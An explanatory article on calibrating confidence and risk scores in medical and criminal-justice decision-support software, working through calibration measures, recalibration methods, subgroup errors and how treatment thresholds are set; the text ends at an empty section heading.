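# Calibration of Confidence Scores in Medical and Legal Decision-Support Software

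## Confidence scores, calibration and held-out tests

Decision-support software in medicine and law assesses cases for the professionals who decide them, such as a doctor judging whether a patient needs treatment tonight or a prison official considering who may leave early. The output often includes a number. If users read that number as a probability, it is a confidence score. The basic test of whether they can read it that way is to compare the scores with how often the outcome occurred. The software has good calibration if the two agree, so that about 20% of all the cases scored at 20% had the outcome.

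At face value, a hospital alert that reads "sepsis risk: 12%" means that about 12 of every 100 patients with that score have or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The accuracy of the score depends on how sepsis is defined and the period the prediction covers. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, counted cases among 198,494 hospital encounters under three established definitions and found rates of 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0%. A 12% score that is accurate under the broadest definition will therefore generally be inaccurate under the narrowest.

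The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN, which gives each prisoner a risk category rather than a percentage. It adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, education and conduct in prison. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a man with 55 points or more on the general scale is classed as "high" risk, and a man with 40 to 54 as "medium". Recidivism is defined as a return to federal custody or a new arrest, excluding most traffic offences, within three years of release. Officials set the cutoffs between categories, and the attorney general changed those on the general scales in April 2022, so a man near a cutoff could change category without any change in his record. Of all the men released in fiscal year 2019, 46.8% met the definition of recidivism. To turn "high"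 into a probability, someone has to count how many men in that category did. Prisoners in the two lowest categories can earn five more days of credit a month towards early release than the others.

### Three things a score can mean

The 12% in the alert is the probability that the patient will have an event. Checking it requires a stated outcome and time period.

Other tools give an answer and attach a number to it, which is the probability that the answer is right. A program that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) might print "normal rhythm, 90%", and a language model might answer a question about a filing deadline and add that it is 90% sure. Of 100 answers marked 90%, about 90 should be correct. The two kinds of number are easy to confuse, and the confusion can be harmful. If the sepsis tool converted its 12% into the answer "no sepsis", its confidence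 in that answer would be 88%, and a doctor who saw "88%" beside the word "sepsis" could think the patient had an 88% chance of sepsis. Even the most likely answer can have a low probability. With ten candidate diagnoses, the best one may have a 35% chance of being right.

A score may also be a position in a ranking rather than a probability. One example comes from COMPAS, a risk and needs assessment that US criminal-justice agencies use. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software first computes a raw score, which for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 in the reference data. It then compares that score with the scores of a "norm group" of other offenders, which the agency selects. The norm group's scores are sorted into ten roughly equal bands, and the software reports the band, or decile, that the person's score falls in. A raw score of 0.3 falls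 in decile 8 of the composite norm group, and deciles 8 to 10 are labelled "high". A "high" label therefore means that the person scored above roughly 70% of the norm group, but it doesn't show how many people with that label go on to reoffend. The guide warns that deciles "can only be interpreted in a relative sense". For example, a low decile for violence need not mean a low risk of violence if the norm group consists of very violent offenders.

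Real sepsis scores are closer to COMPAS than to the imagined alert. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a US maker of electronic health records. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, but they note that a score of 60 did not equate to a 60% risk. They also report that at a threshold of 9, 11.4% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. That figure covers everyone who reached 9 or more, including patients who reached 50 or 80, so it is not the risk of a patient who scores 9, and its closeness to 9 is not evidence that the score is a percentage.

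The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the score at which this version of the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. At the University of Michigan that score was 14, and 13% of the flagged encounters were true cases. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta it was 37, and 25% were true cases. Epic, the vendor, described the output of the model's first version as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", a phrase that is hard to assign to any of the three meanings (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

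### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, Epic's model reached 0.89 on the definition of sepsis that its developers had trained it to predict.

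Calibration compares scores with how often the outcome occurs, rather than with one another. If S is the score and Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, a tool is perfectly calibrated when P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s it gives. This means that the outcome occurs in a fraction s of the cases scored s.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Three tools each score the same ten patients, two of whom have sepsis.

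| Patient | Sepsis | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | yes | 85% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | no | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | no | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | no | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| 6 | no | 75% | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 70% | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | no | 70% | 0% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Average score** | | 75% | 20% | 20% |
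| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Tool A gives the patient with sepsis the higher score in all 16 possible pairs of a patient with sepsis and a patient without, so its AUROC is exactly 1. But its scores are far too high as probabilities. They add up to 7.5 expected cases when there were two, and patient 10, who is healthy, gets a 60% risk. Dividing every score by ten would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

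Tool C makes the opposite trade. It gives everyone the base rate, 20%, and two patients in ten do have sepsis, so its calibration is perfect and it is useless for deciding whom to examine. Tool B is the one a hospital would want if it had to take the numbers at face value: of the five patients at 40%, two have sepsis, and of the five at 0%, none do. (Ten cases are far too few to judge a real tool. They only show the arithmetic.)

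Tool B gives patient 3 a score of 40% and tool C gives the same patient 20%, yet both tools are perfectly calibrated. This is possible because calibration is a property of the group of people who share a score. Scores can match frequencies across a whole group while being too high for some of its members and too low for others, so calibration does not guarantee that a score is right for any one person. A stricter standard would require scores to match frequencies for every possible combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this "strong" calibration and regard it as utopian.

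Real models can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had compared on two million UK patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. Under the traditional rule of treating anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. A comparison based on AUROC alone would slightly favor NICE Framingham despite its overestimates.

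Underestimating risk can deny people treatment. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a heart-attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. The error would not change the model's AUROC, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 2% and go without a preventive drug that would have helped. Anyone who acts on the probabilities themselves therefore needs to check calibration separately. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and observed frequency across groups of cases with similar scores.

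### Training, recalibration and test data

Calibration should be checked on cases that were not used to build the model. A model that fits its training cases too closely picks up chance patterns along with the real ones, a fault known as overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues report that such a model usually ranks new patients less accurately and gives risk estimates that are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A test on the training cases would hide these errors, because the chance patterns do hold in those cases.

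Developers divide cases with known outcomes into separate sets. An algorithm adjusts the model until its output fits the outcomes in the training set. Developers use a second set to choose between versions of the model and to recalibrate it, which means adjusting the finished model's scores to match observed frequencies. If 12 of every 100 patients in this set with a raw score near 60 had sepsis, the recalibrated tool would show 12% wherever it used to show 60. Developers use a third set, the test set, only to measure how well the final tool performs. Keeping test cases out of recalibration matters as much as keeping them out of training, because a correction fitted to a set of cases will almost automatically match those cases. Cases outside the training set are called "held out", and calibration figures normally come from a held-out set.

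A patient's electrocardiograms resemble one another more than they resemble a stranger's. If developers assign records at random, three of a patient's five electrocardiograms may end up in the training set and two in the test set, so the model is no longer tested only on new patients. The standard remedy is to put all of a patient's records in the same set. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) began by splitting four large collections of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and health records this way in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*. Researchers can also separate the sets by time. The hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's model locally on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023 and evaluated it on encounters from March to August 2024. The researchers reported no overlap between the training population and the study cohort.

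### What a held-out test supports

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients given a 12% sepsis risk score, and 120 of them had sepsis. Applying that result to a doctor's next patient requires an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. It means that, with the finished model held fixed, swapping tested and future cases would not change their joint distribution. In other words, if someone shuffled the two groups together and removed the dates, nothing systematic about the patients, their scores or their outcomes would show which cases came from which group. If the assumption holds, the frequency in the test set is a fair estimate of the future frequency, subject to sampling error. If it fails, the scores may still be right, but the test is no longer evidence that they are.

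The condition can be stated more loosely as "tested on patients from the same population." Swaminathan and colleagues point out that, for calibration, one cannot define the population without knowing what influences calibration. Geography is often a poor guide. They cite a model of the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, that researchers had developed in the general community and that underestimated risk for stroke patients at an academic hospital. A prostate-cancer model also underestimated risk, possibly because doctors had gone from taking six tissue samples in a biopsy to taking twelve, which would find more cancer even if the patients had not changed.

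Recalibrating a model on local cases still assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. In one hypothetical scenario, a hospital recalibrates a cancer model on its own past patients just before it adopts another hospital's way of grading tumours. Although the recalibrated model fits those past patients, the original would have worked better for the hospital's future patients.

Developers know to look for these differences of place, time and practice. Patients at the same hospital in the same year can also differ in whether their records were in the training data. A tool's deployment population is the people on whom it is used after release, and a data contributor is anyone whose records were in its training data. The two groups often overlap. Knolle and colleagues report that Germany's national breast-screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the same population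 it now screens, and women return for screening at regular intervals. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had fine-tuned Epic's model on records of their own past inpatients before using it, and some of those inpatients have presumably returned. A prisoner whose earlier release supplied data for a rearrest tool can also be assessed with that tool after a later conviction. Hospitals usually cannot tell which of their patients are data contributors, because developers remove names and other identifiers from the records before training.

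Train–test leakage means that the training and test data contain the same people or cases, or information about them, which makes the test unsound. Training–deployment overlap means that the tool is later used on some of the people whose data was used to train it. This can happen even when the training and test data were properly separated and the test result is correct for everyone in the test set.

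A patient-wise split keeps every test patient out of the training data, but some patients seen in deployment may have been in it. Suppose a sepsis tool is well calibrated on held-out patients and shows 12% for a woman whose earlier admissions were used to train it. The held-out test doesn't establish whether her risk is about 12%.

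## How calibration error is measured

A hospital with a properly held-out test set still has to decide how to summarise the differences between scores and outcomes. The common measures can give very different impressions of the same tool. Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 held-out patients one of three scores:

| Score | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
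| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 220 | 173 | 0.173 | 0.047 |

All three scores are too high. The error is largest in the smallest group, which is also the group doctors are most likely to treat.

### Ratio, intercept and slope

The simplest measure compares totals. If sᵢ is the score of patient i, and yᵢ is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not, the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is

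O:E = Σyᵢ / Σsᵢ

The ratio of observed to expected events in the example is 173/220, or 0.79. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high on average, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, which was 23% more than the scores implied.

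Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the ratio. If 80 of the 600 low-scoring patients and 90 of the 300 middle-scoring patients had experienced the outcome, the ratio would be exactly 1 despite the gap of 0.20 in the top-scoring group.

The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). An analyst fits the model

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(s)

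and reports a, which is 0 if the scores are right on average. In the example a is −0.37, so the odds of the outcome are about 31% lower than the scores imply. The intercept has the same blind spot as the ratio and is harder to interpret.

The calibration slope shows whether the scores are too spread out. Here the analyst also estimates a multiplier, β:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β · logit(s)

The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. In the example, the slope is 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.97. The slope does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a tool that doubled everyone's true odds would have a slope of exactly 1. It also reduces a curve to a straight line. On the log-odds scale, the observed frequencies in the example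 rise at a rate of 1.00 between the two lower scores and 0.65 between the two upper ones, so 0.82 is too low for the first range and too high for the second.

### Curves and averages of gaps

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency, P(Y = 1 | S = s), against the score s. For a perfectly calibrated tool, it follows the diagonal. In the example, all three points fall below the diagonal, and the one at 0.7 is far below it. Real tools produce many different scores, so analysts either group patients with similar scores or fit a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. The curve shows which scores are too high and which are too low, but its shape depends on the grouping or smoothing, and it can be very uncertain at scores that few patients receive.

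The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. For groups, or "bins", numbered k, with nₖ patients, average score sₖ and observed frequency oₖ,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |oₖ − sₖ|

In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.047. A vendor could truthfully report an average error of less than five percentage points, even though patients scored 0.7 have only a 50% risk. ECE also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low, because it uses absolute gaps.

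The maximum calibration error takes the largest gap instead of the average:

MCE = maxₖ |oₖ − sₖ|

The maximum calibration error is 0.20 in the example, which is the figure a doctor treating high-risk patients would want. But it counts a bin of one patient as much as a bin of 600. If the only patient in a bin has a score of 0.7 and doesn't have the outcome, the maximum error is at least 0.70, however well calibrated the tool is. The integrated calibration index avoids bins by averaging the absolute distance between each patient's score and a smoothed calibration curve, but its value depends on the smoothing method.

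The Brier score is the average squared difference between scores and outcomes:

Brier = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Where all the patients in a group share a score, it splits exactly into three parts, with o as the overall event rate:

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is calibration error. The second, often called resolution, measures how far the groups' event rates differ from the average, and the third is the uncertainty before anyone uses the tool. In the example, 0.1304 = 0.0050 − 0.0177 + 0.1431. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the 100 patients at the top account for 80% of the calibration term but only 43% of the ECE.

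A better Brier score does not imply better calibration. A tool that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.173 would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.143, which is worse than 0.130. The Brier score also depends on how common the outcome is. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a tool that gives everyone 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent even though the tool doesn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

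Unlike ECE, the Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning that its expected value is best only when the scores are the true probabilities. So nobody can improve their expected Brier score by reporting a probability they know to be wrong.

### Why ECE depends on bins and is rarely zero

Suppose a tool gives 100 patients a score of 0.11 and 19 of them have the outcome, and it gives another 100 a score of 0.19 and 11 have the outcome. The tool has given the higher score to the lower-risk group. If one bin covers scores from 0.10 to 0.20, the average score and the observed frequency are both 0.15, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the bins are half as wide, the groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.08. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes this as binning concealing opposite residuals, where a residual is the difference between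 an outcome and its score.

Narrower bins average away less miscalibration but contain fewer patients, which adds noise. If a perfectly calibrated tool is tested on 500 patients in ten bins of 50, with event rates near 20%, the observed frequency in each bin will differ from the true one by chance, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 0.057. The average absolute size of an approximately normal error is about 0.80 standard errors, which is 0.045 here. Because ECE averages absolute gaps, chance errors above and below the true frequency add up rather than cancel. The perfectly calibrated tool will therefore have an ECE of about 0.045, almost the same as the 0.047 of the tool that was wrong by 20 points at the top.

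An ECE is hard to interpret without this chance level. For 1,000 patients with the three scores in the worked example, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.016 by chance, so an ECE of 0.047 is evidence of a real error. With ten bins of 500 patients and event rates near 20%, the chance level falls to 0.014.

Chance error can also make ECE favour uninformative tools. If a tool gives all 500 patients a score of 0.2, they all fall in one bin and the expected ECE is only 0.014, compared with 0.045 for the flawless tool that distinguishes between them. A developer who chose between the two by ECE would usually pick the uninformative one. Theorists call a calibration measure "truthful" if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), on previously known measures even a miscalibrated predictor can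 have a lower expected error than one that reports the true probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) constructs a squared version of binned ECE that is truthful under any binning rule that ignores the outcomes. However, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that when forecasts and outcomes arrive one after another, exact truthfulness is incompatible with basic requirements of a calibration measure.

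Some worrying calibration results persist when the number of bins changes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify clinical conditions, found that changing the number of bins moderately altered the overall ECE, but the error remained substantially higher for the positive class than for the negative class.

### Sample size and recommended measures

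Small test sets make calibration curves unreliable. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the simulation assumed the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0% to 30% among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%.

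An older rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which resampled a large dataset to test six published models. Riley and colleagues replace the rule with a calculation for each model. The researcher specifies the expected event rate, the expected performance and the distribution of scores, then chooses how narrow the confidence intervals should be. The sample size is the largest number required for any of the measures. For the covid-19 model, the O:E ratio required 423 patients and the AUROC 347, but a confidence interval of width 0.3 for the calibration slope required 949, with 408 events.

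With 949 patients, the simulated curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of their range. With 200 events (466 patients), the spread was 15 to 20 points. Narrowing the slope's interval to a width of 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and reduce the spread only to about 5 to 10 points, which the researchers thought hard to justify.

These figures depend on their inputs. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applied Riley's method to the same covid-19 model and found that 1,056 patients were needed. A Bayesian version of the method, which allows for uncertainty about the model's performance, gave 1,181. Far more patients are needed when the outcome is rare. At a sepsis rate of 2%, it would take 10,000 encounters to observe even the 200 events required by the old rule.

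Even with a large test set, some uncertainty remains because another training sample of the same size would have produced a slightly different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separated this variation from the variation due to a finite test set. In their case study, variation from the training sample accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, so testing more patients would do little to make the slope more certain. A hospital buying a finished tool can treat the model as fixed and use the ordinary confidence interval, but variation between training samples matters more to a hospital that will have the model retrained on its own records.

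The choice of measure has also become more settled. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version of Van Calster's review published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, considers 32 measures and recommends four things as essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome. ECE is not on the list. The preprint explains that a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others, which is easy to see on a plot but not in a summary number. It allows a lighter check with the O:E ratio and slope when developers test a model on the population they built it for.

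Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a significance test of whether the observed frequencies in groups of cases match the scores. Its result depends on sample size, so a poorly calibrated model can pass in a small study and a model with only trivial error can fail in a very large one.

### Proposed replacements for ECE

Better binning cannot fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem about the squared form of ECE. If a model's scores cover some interval around a value c, then for any method of estimating the error there is a population in which the method's average estimate is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125 on the squared scale, equivalent to a gap of about 35 percentage points, and more data does not reduce it. This is because scores with many decimal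 places rarely repeat, so an analyst has to assume that patients with nearly equal scores have nearly equal risks, and the theorem covers populations where that is false. Clinical risks probably change fairly smoothly with the score, so an estimate may still be useful, but no method can guarantee accuracy for every population.

Their alternative, rankECE, needs no bins. The analyst sorts the patients by score, calculates each residual rᵢ = yᵢ − sᵢ, and averages the products of neighbouring residuals:

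rankECE = (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙ₋₁rₙ) / n

If the tool is perfectly calibrated, neighbouring residuals are unrelated and average zero, so their positive and negative products cancel. If the scores in some region are 0.20 too high, the residuals there average −0.20 and their products average about 0.04. The expected value of rankECE cannot exceed the true squared error and is zero only under perfect calibration. Binned ECE can have an expected value of zero even when the tool is miscalibrated, as the example of the two swapped groups shows.

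Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, treat measurement as a prediction problem. They split the test cases into five parts, use four to learn a correction to the scores, and test it on the fifth. If the correction raises a patient's score, the patient contributes y − s to the average; if it lowers the score, the patient contributes s − y. A correction that only fits noise contributes about zero on new cases, so noise does not inflate the estimate as it does with ECE. The drawback is that the estimate tends to be too low.

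The comparison used 176 real binary classifiers, with new outcomes simulated from known probabilities. Most methods that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated calibration error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. The methods were closer in average accuracy, and for the usual absolute error, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using 15 equal-sized bins. Many of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results provide little evidence about badly calibrated tools. For a binary risk score, equal-sized bins still seem adequate if the analyst also reports the chance level.

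V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which Berta and colleagues define relative to the outcome that the model considers more likely. In the worked example, a score of 0.1 overestimates the risk, so the tool is underconfident in the answer "no event". Every score in the example overestimates the risk, but of the total error of 0.047, 0.027 is underconfidence and 0.020 is overconfidence.

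A different complaint is that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 at 55% confidence like a gap of 0.05 at 95%, where it doubles the expected rate of errors. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), which applies to confidence in an answer:

CSR = (1/n) Σ 1 / (1 − confidence), summed over the wrong answers

Perfect calibration gives a CSR of about 1, and higher values indicate overconfidence. One wrong answer at 99.99% confidence among 1,000 adds 10 to the CSR but at most 0.001 to the ECE. This sensitivity makes the CSR useful for tools that should almost never be wrong at very high confidence, but it is less suitable for risk scores. Converting the worked example's scores to answers, with "event" for 0.7 and "no event" for the rest, gives a CSR of 0.90. That suggests slight underconfidence, because the 900 underconfident "no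 event" answers outweigh the 100 "event" answers, half of which are wrong.

A doctor reading one patient's score may care more about errors near that score than about any average. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes a Local Predictive Value, the share of correct predictions among cases with similar confidence. In the worked example, it would be 50% for a score of 0.7. A second version, the Credible Predictive Value, combines this share with the tool's overall predictive value to make the estimate more stable when there are few similar cases.

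### How recalibration works

Suppose the hospital recalibrates the tool on the 1,000 patients in the worked example and will test the result on others. Three common methods give different corrections:

| Original score | Observed frequency | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.080 | 0.086 |
| 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.287 |
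| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.500 | 0.713 |

**Platt scaling** in this form uses the same regression as the calibration slope. The analyst converts each score to log-odds, fits α and β to the outcomes, and applies the fitted formula to new patients. Here α is −0.55 and β is 0.82. A score of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.847. The formula changes this to −0.55 + 0.82 × 0.847, or about 0.14, which is a probability of about 0.54. The method works with fairly small samples because it estimates only two numbers. But it can only shift and stretch the scores, so it overcorrects the middle group and undercorrects the top one.

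**Isotonic regression** assumes only that risk does not fall as the score rises. The analyst sorts the cases by score and starts with the observed frequency at each one. Wherever a higher score has a lower frequency, the analyst pools the two groups and gives both their combined frequency, repeating this until no decreases remain. If 18 of 100 patients at 0.20 and 14 of 100 at 0.25 had the outcome, both groups would get 0.16. The frequencies in the worked example already rise, so they become the corrected scores. The method can fit a curve of almost any rising shape, but it also fits random variation. If the patient with the highest score happens to have the outcome, the corrected score at that level is 100%.

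**Temperature scaling** comes from neural networks that choose among several classes. The network produces a number zⱼ for each class j, and the analyst divides all of them by one constant T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T)

The analyst chooses the T that gives the observed outcomes the highest likelihood. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With two classes, the formula divides the log-odds of the score by T, so a score of 0.5 never changes because its log-odds are zero.

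Temperature scaling has a single parameter, T, which moves all scores away from 0.5 or all scores towards it. This is a serious limitation in the worked example, where the two lower scores need to move away from 0.5 and the top one towards it. The 900 patients with lower scores largely determine the fit, so T comes out at 0.93 and the top score moves from 0.70 to 0.71, although the observed frequency is 0.50.

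Temperature scaling does not change the AUROC of a binary classifier, because dividing the log-odds by a positive constant keeps them in the same order. The same is true of Platt scaling when β is positive. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two patients has the higher probability for a given class, because each probability also depends on the logits for the other classes.

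Recalibration can bring scores closer to observed frequencies without making the tool better at distinguishing between patients. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women, its calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal and every strictly proper measure improved, but most summary measures of classification, including accuracy at a fixed threshold, became markedly worse. A hospital that judged the correction by accuracy might have rejected it. Recalibration also does not always remove overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested standard methods on real datasets and found that some corrected scores were still risky by their measure.

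### Calibrated overall, wrong in a subgroup

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.2, and 200 have the outcome. The calibration is perfect. Now divide the patients by a characteristic that the tool ignores:

| Group | Patients with score 0.2 | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 128 | 0.16 |
| B | 200 | 72 | 0.36 |
| **All** | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |

Patients in group B have almost twice the risk that the tool reports. The O:E ratio is 1, the gap at 0.2 is zero and the calibration curve passes through the diagonal. In general, the frequency at a score s is an average over groups g:

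P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(G = g | S = s) · P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g)

A tool's scores can be calibrated overall but wrong within groups, because errors in different groups can cancel. If the scores are right within every group, they are also right overall. A smaller group can have a larger error without much effect on the total. In this example, an opposite error of only 0.04 in group A balances an error of 0.16 in group B.

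Ordinary recalibration cannot fix this. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and binary temperature scaling map each score to a single corrected score, so patients in A and B who both had 0.2 will still share a score. The developer has to add the missing characteristic to the model or recalibrate each group separately. Both remedies require someone to have thought of the group and recorded who belongs to it. Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for important subgroups, and plot ADNEX separately by menopausal status. The same check applies to racial groups in a tool that predicts rearrest.

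Data quickly runs short when calibration is checked by subgroup. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a dataset on acute kidney injury in which 72% of patients are White. A random sample of 511, the minimum for developing the model under one standard calculation, would contain about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, and 13 is too few for a useful calibration curve. Testing many groups also produces false positives, since at the usual 5% significance level about one in 20 well-calibrated groups will appear miscalibrated by chance.

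Both difficulties arise only when the test set contains some members of the group. A patient-wise split leaves no data contributors in the test set, so an analyst cannot draw a separate curve for them, however large the set is.

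## How a threshold for relying on a score is set

Whether an error in a score harms anyone depends on the decision based on it. If a doctor gives antibiotics to every patient whose score shows a risk of 10% or more, a patient whose true risk is 30% gets them whether the tool shows 25% or 60%. A patient whose true risk is 5% gets them only if the tool overstates the risk as 10% or more. The reliance threshold is the score that determines whether a user or a rule acts on the tool's output or hands the case to a person.

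### The treatment threshold

The standard derivation comes from the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out as follows. A doctor has no further tests available and has to choose between treating a patient and not treating. The patient has the condition with probability p. Each of the four possible results has a utility, a number for how good it is: U₁ for a treated patient with the condition, U₂ for a treated patient without it, U₃ for an untreated patient with it and U₄ for an untreated patient without it. The expected utilities are

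treat: p · U₁ + (1 − p) · U₂

do not treat: p · U₃ + (1 − p) · U₄

The benefit of treating someone who has the condition is B = U₁ − U₃, and the harm of treating someone who doesn't is H = U₄ − U₂. Subtracting the second line from the first gives pB − (1 − p)H. Treatment is worthwhile when this is positive, and it is zero at

t = H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. If B = 9H, the threshold is 10%, because at a true risk of 10% the average gain (0.1 × 9H) equals the average loss (0.9 × H).

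If patients with a score of 10% truly have a 5% risk, treating them gains 0.05 × 9H = 0.45H and loses 0.95H, so each of them is worse off by 0.5H on average. The doctor has applied the rule correctly and the threshold is right for the treatment, so the loss comes entirely from the error in the score.

A stated threshold also implies a judgment about how benefits compare with harms. A 2013 US guideline recommended cholesterol-lowering statins for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold implies that the benefit of statins to someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

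The formula assumes that B and H stay the same whatever p is. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this fails when the treatment is meant to prevent the same event that defines the disease, such as another blood clot in a patient who has already had one. They treat the underlying disease as certain and derive a threshold for the risk of the event instead. This threshold is the risk of serious harm from the treatment divided by the fraction of events that the treatment prevents. If a blood thinner caused major bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of new clots, it would be worthwhile above a clot risk of 2.5%. A patient who considered a major bleed twice as bad as a clot would have a threshold of 5%.

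When a further test is available, the doctor needs two thresholds instead of one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derive a lower threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two thresholds, the benefit of testing outweighs its risks.

### Why accuracy data cannot supply the threshold

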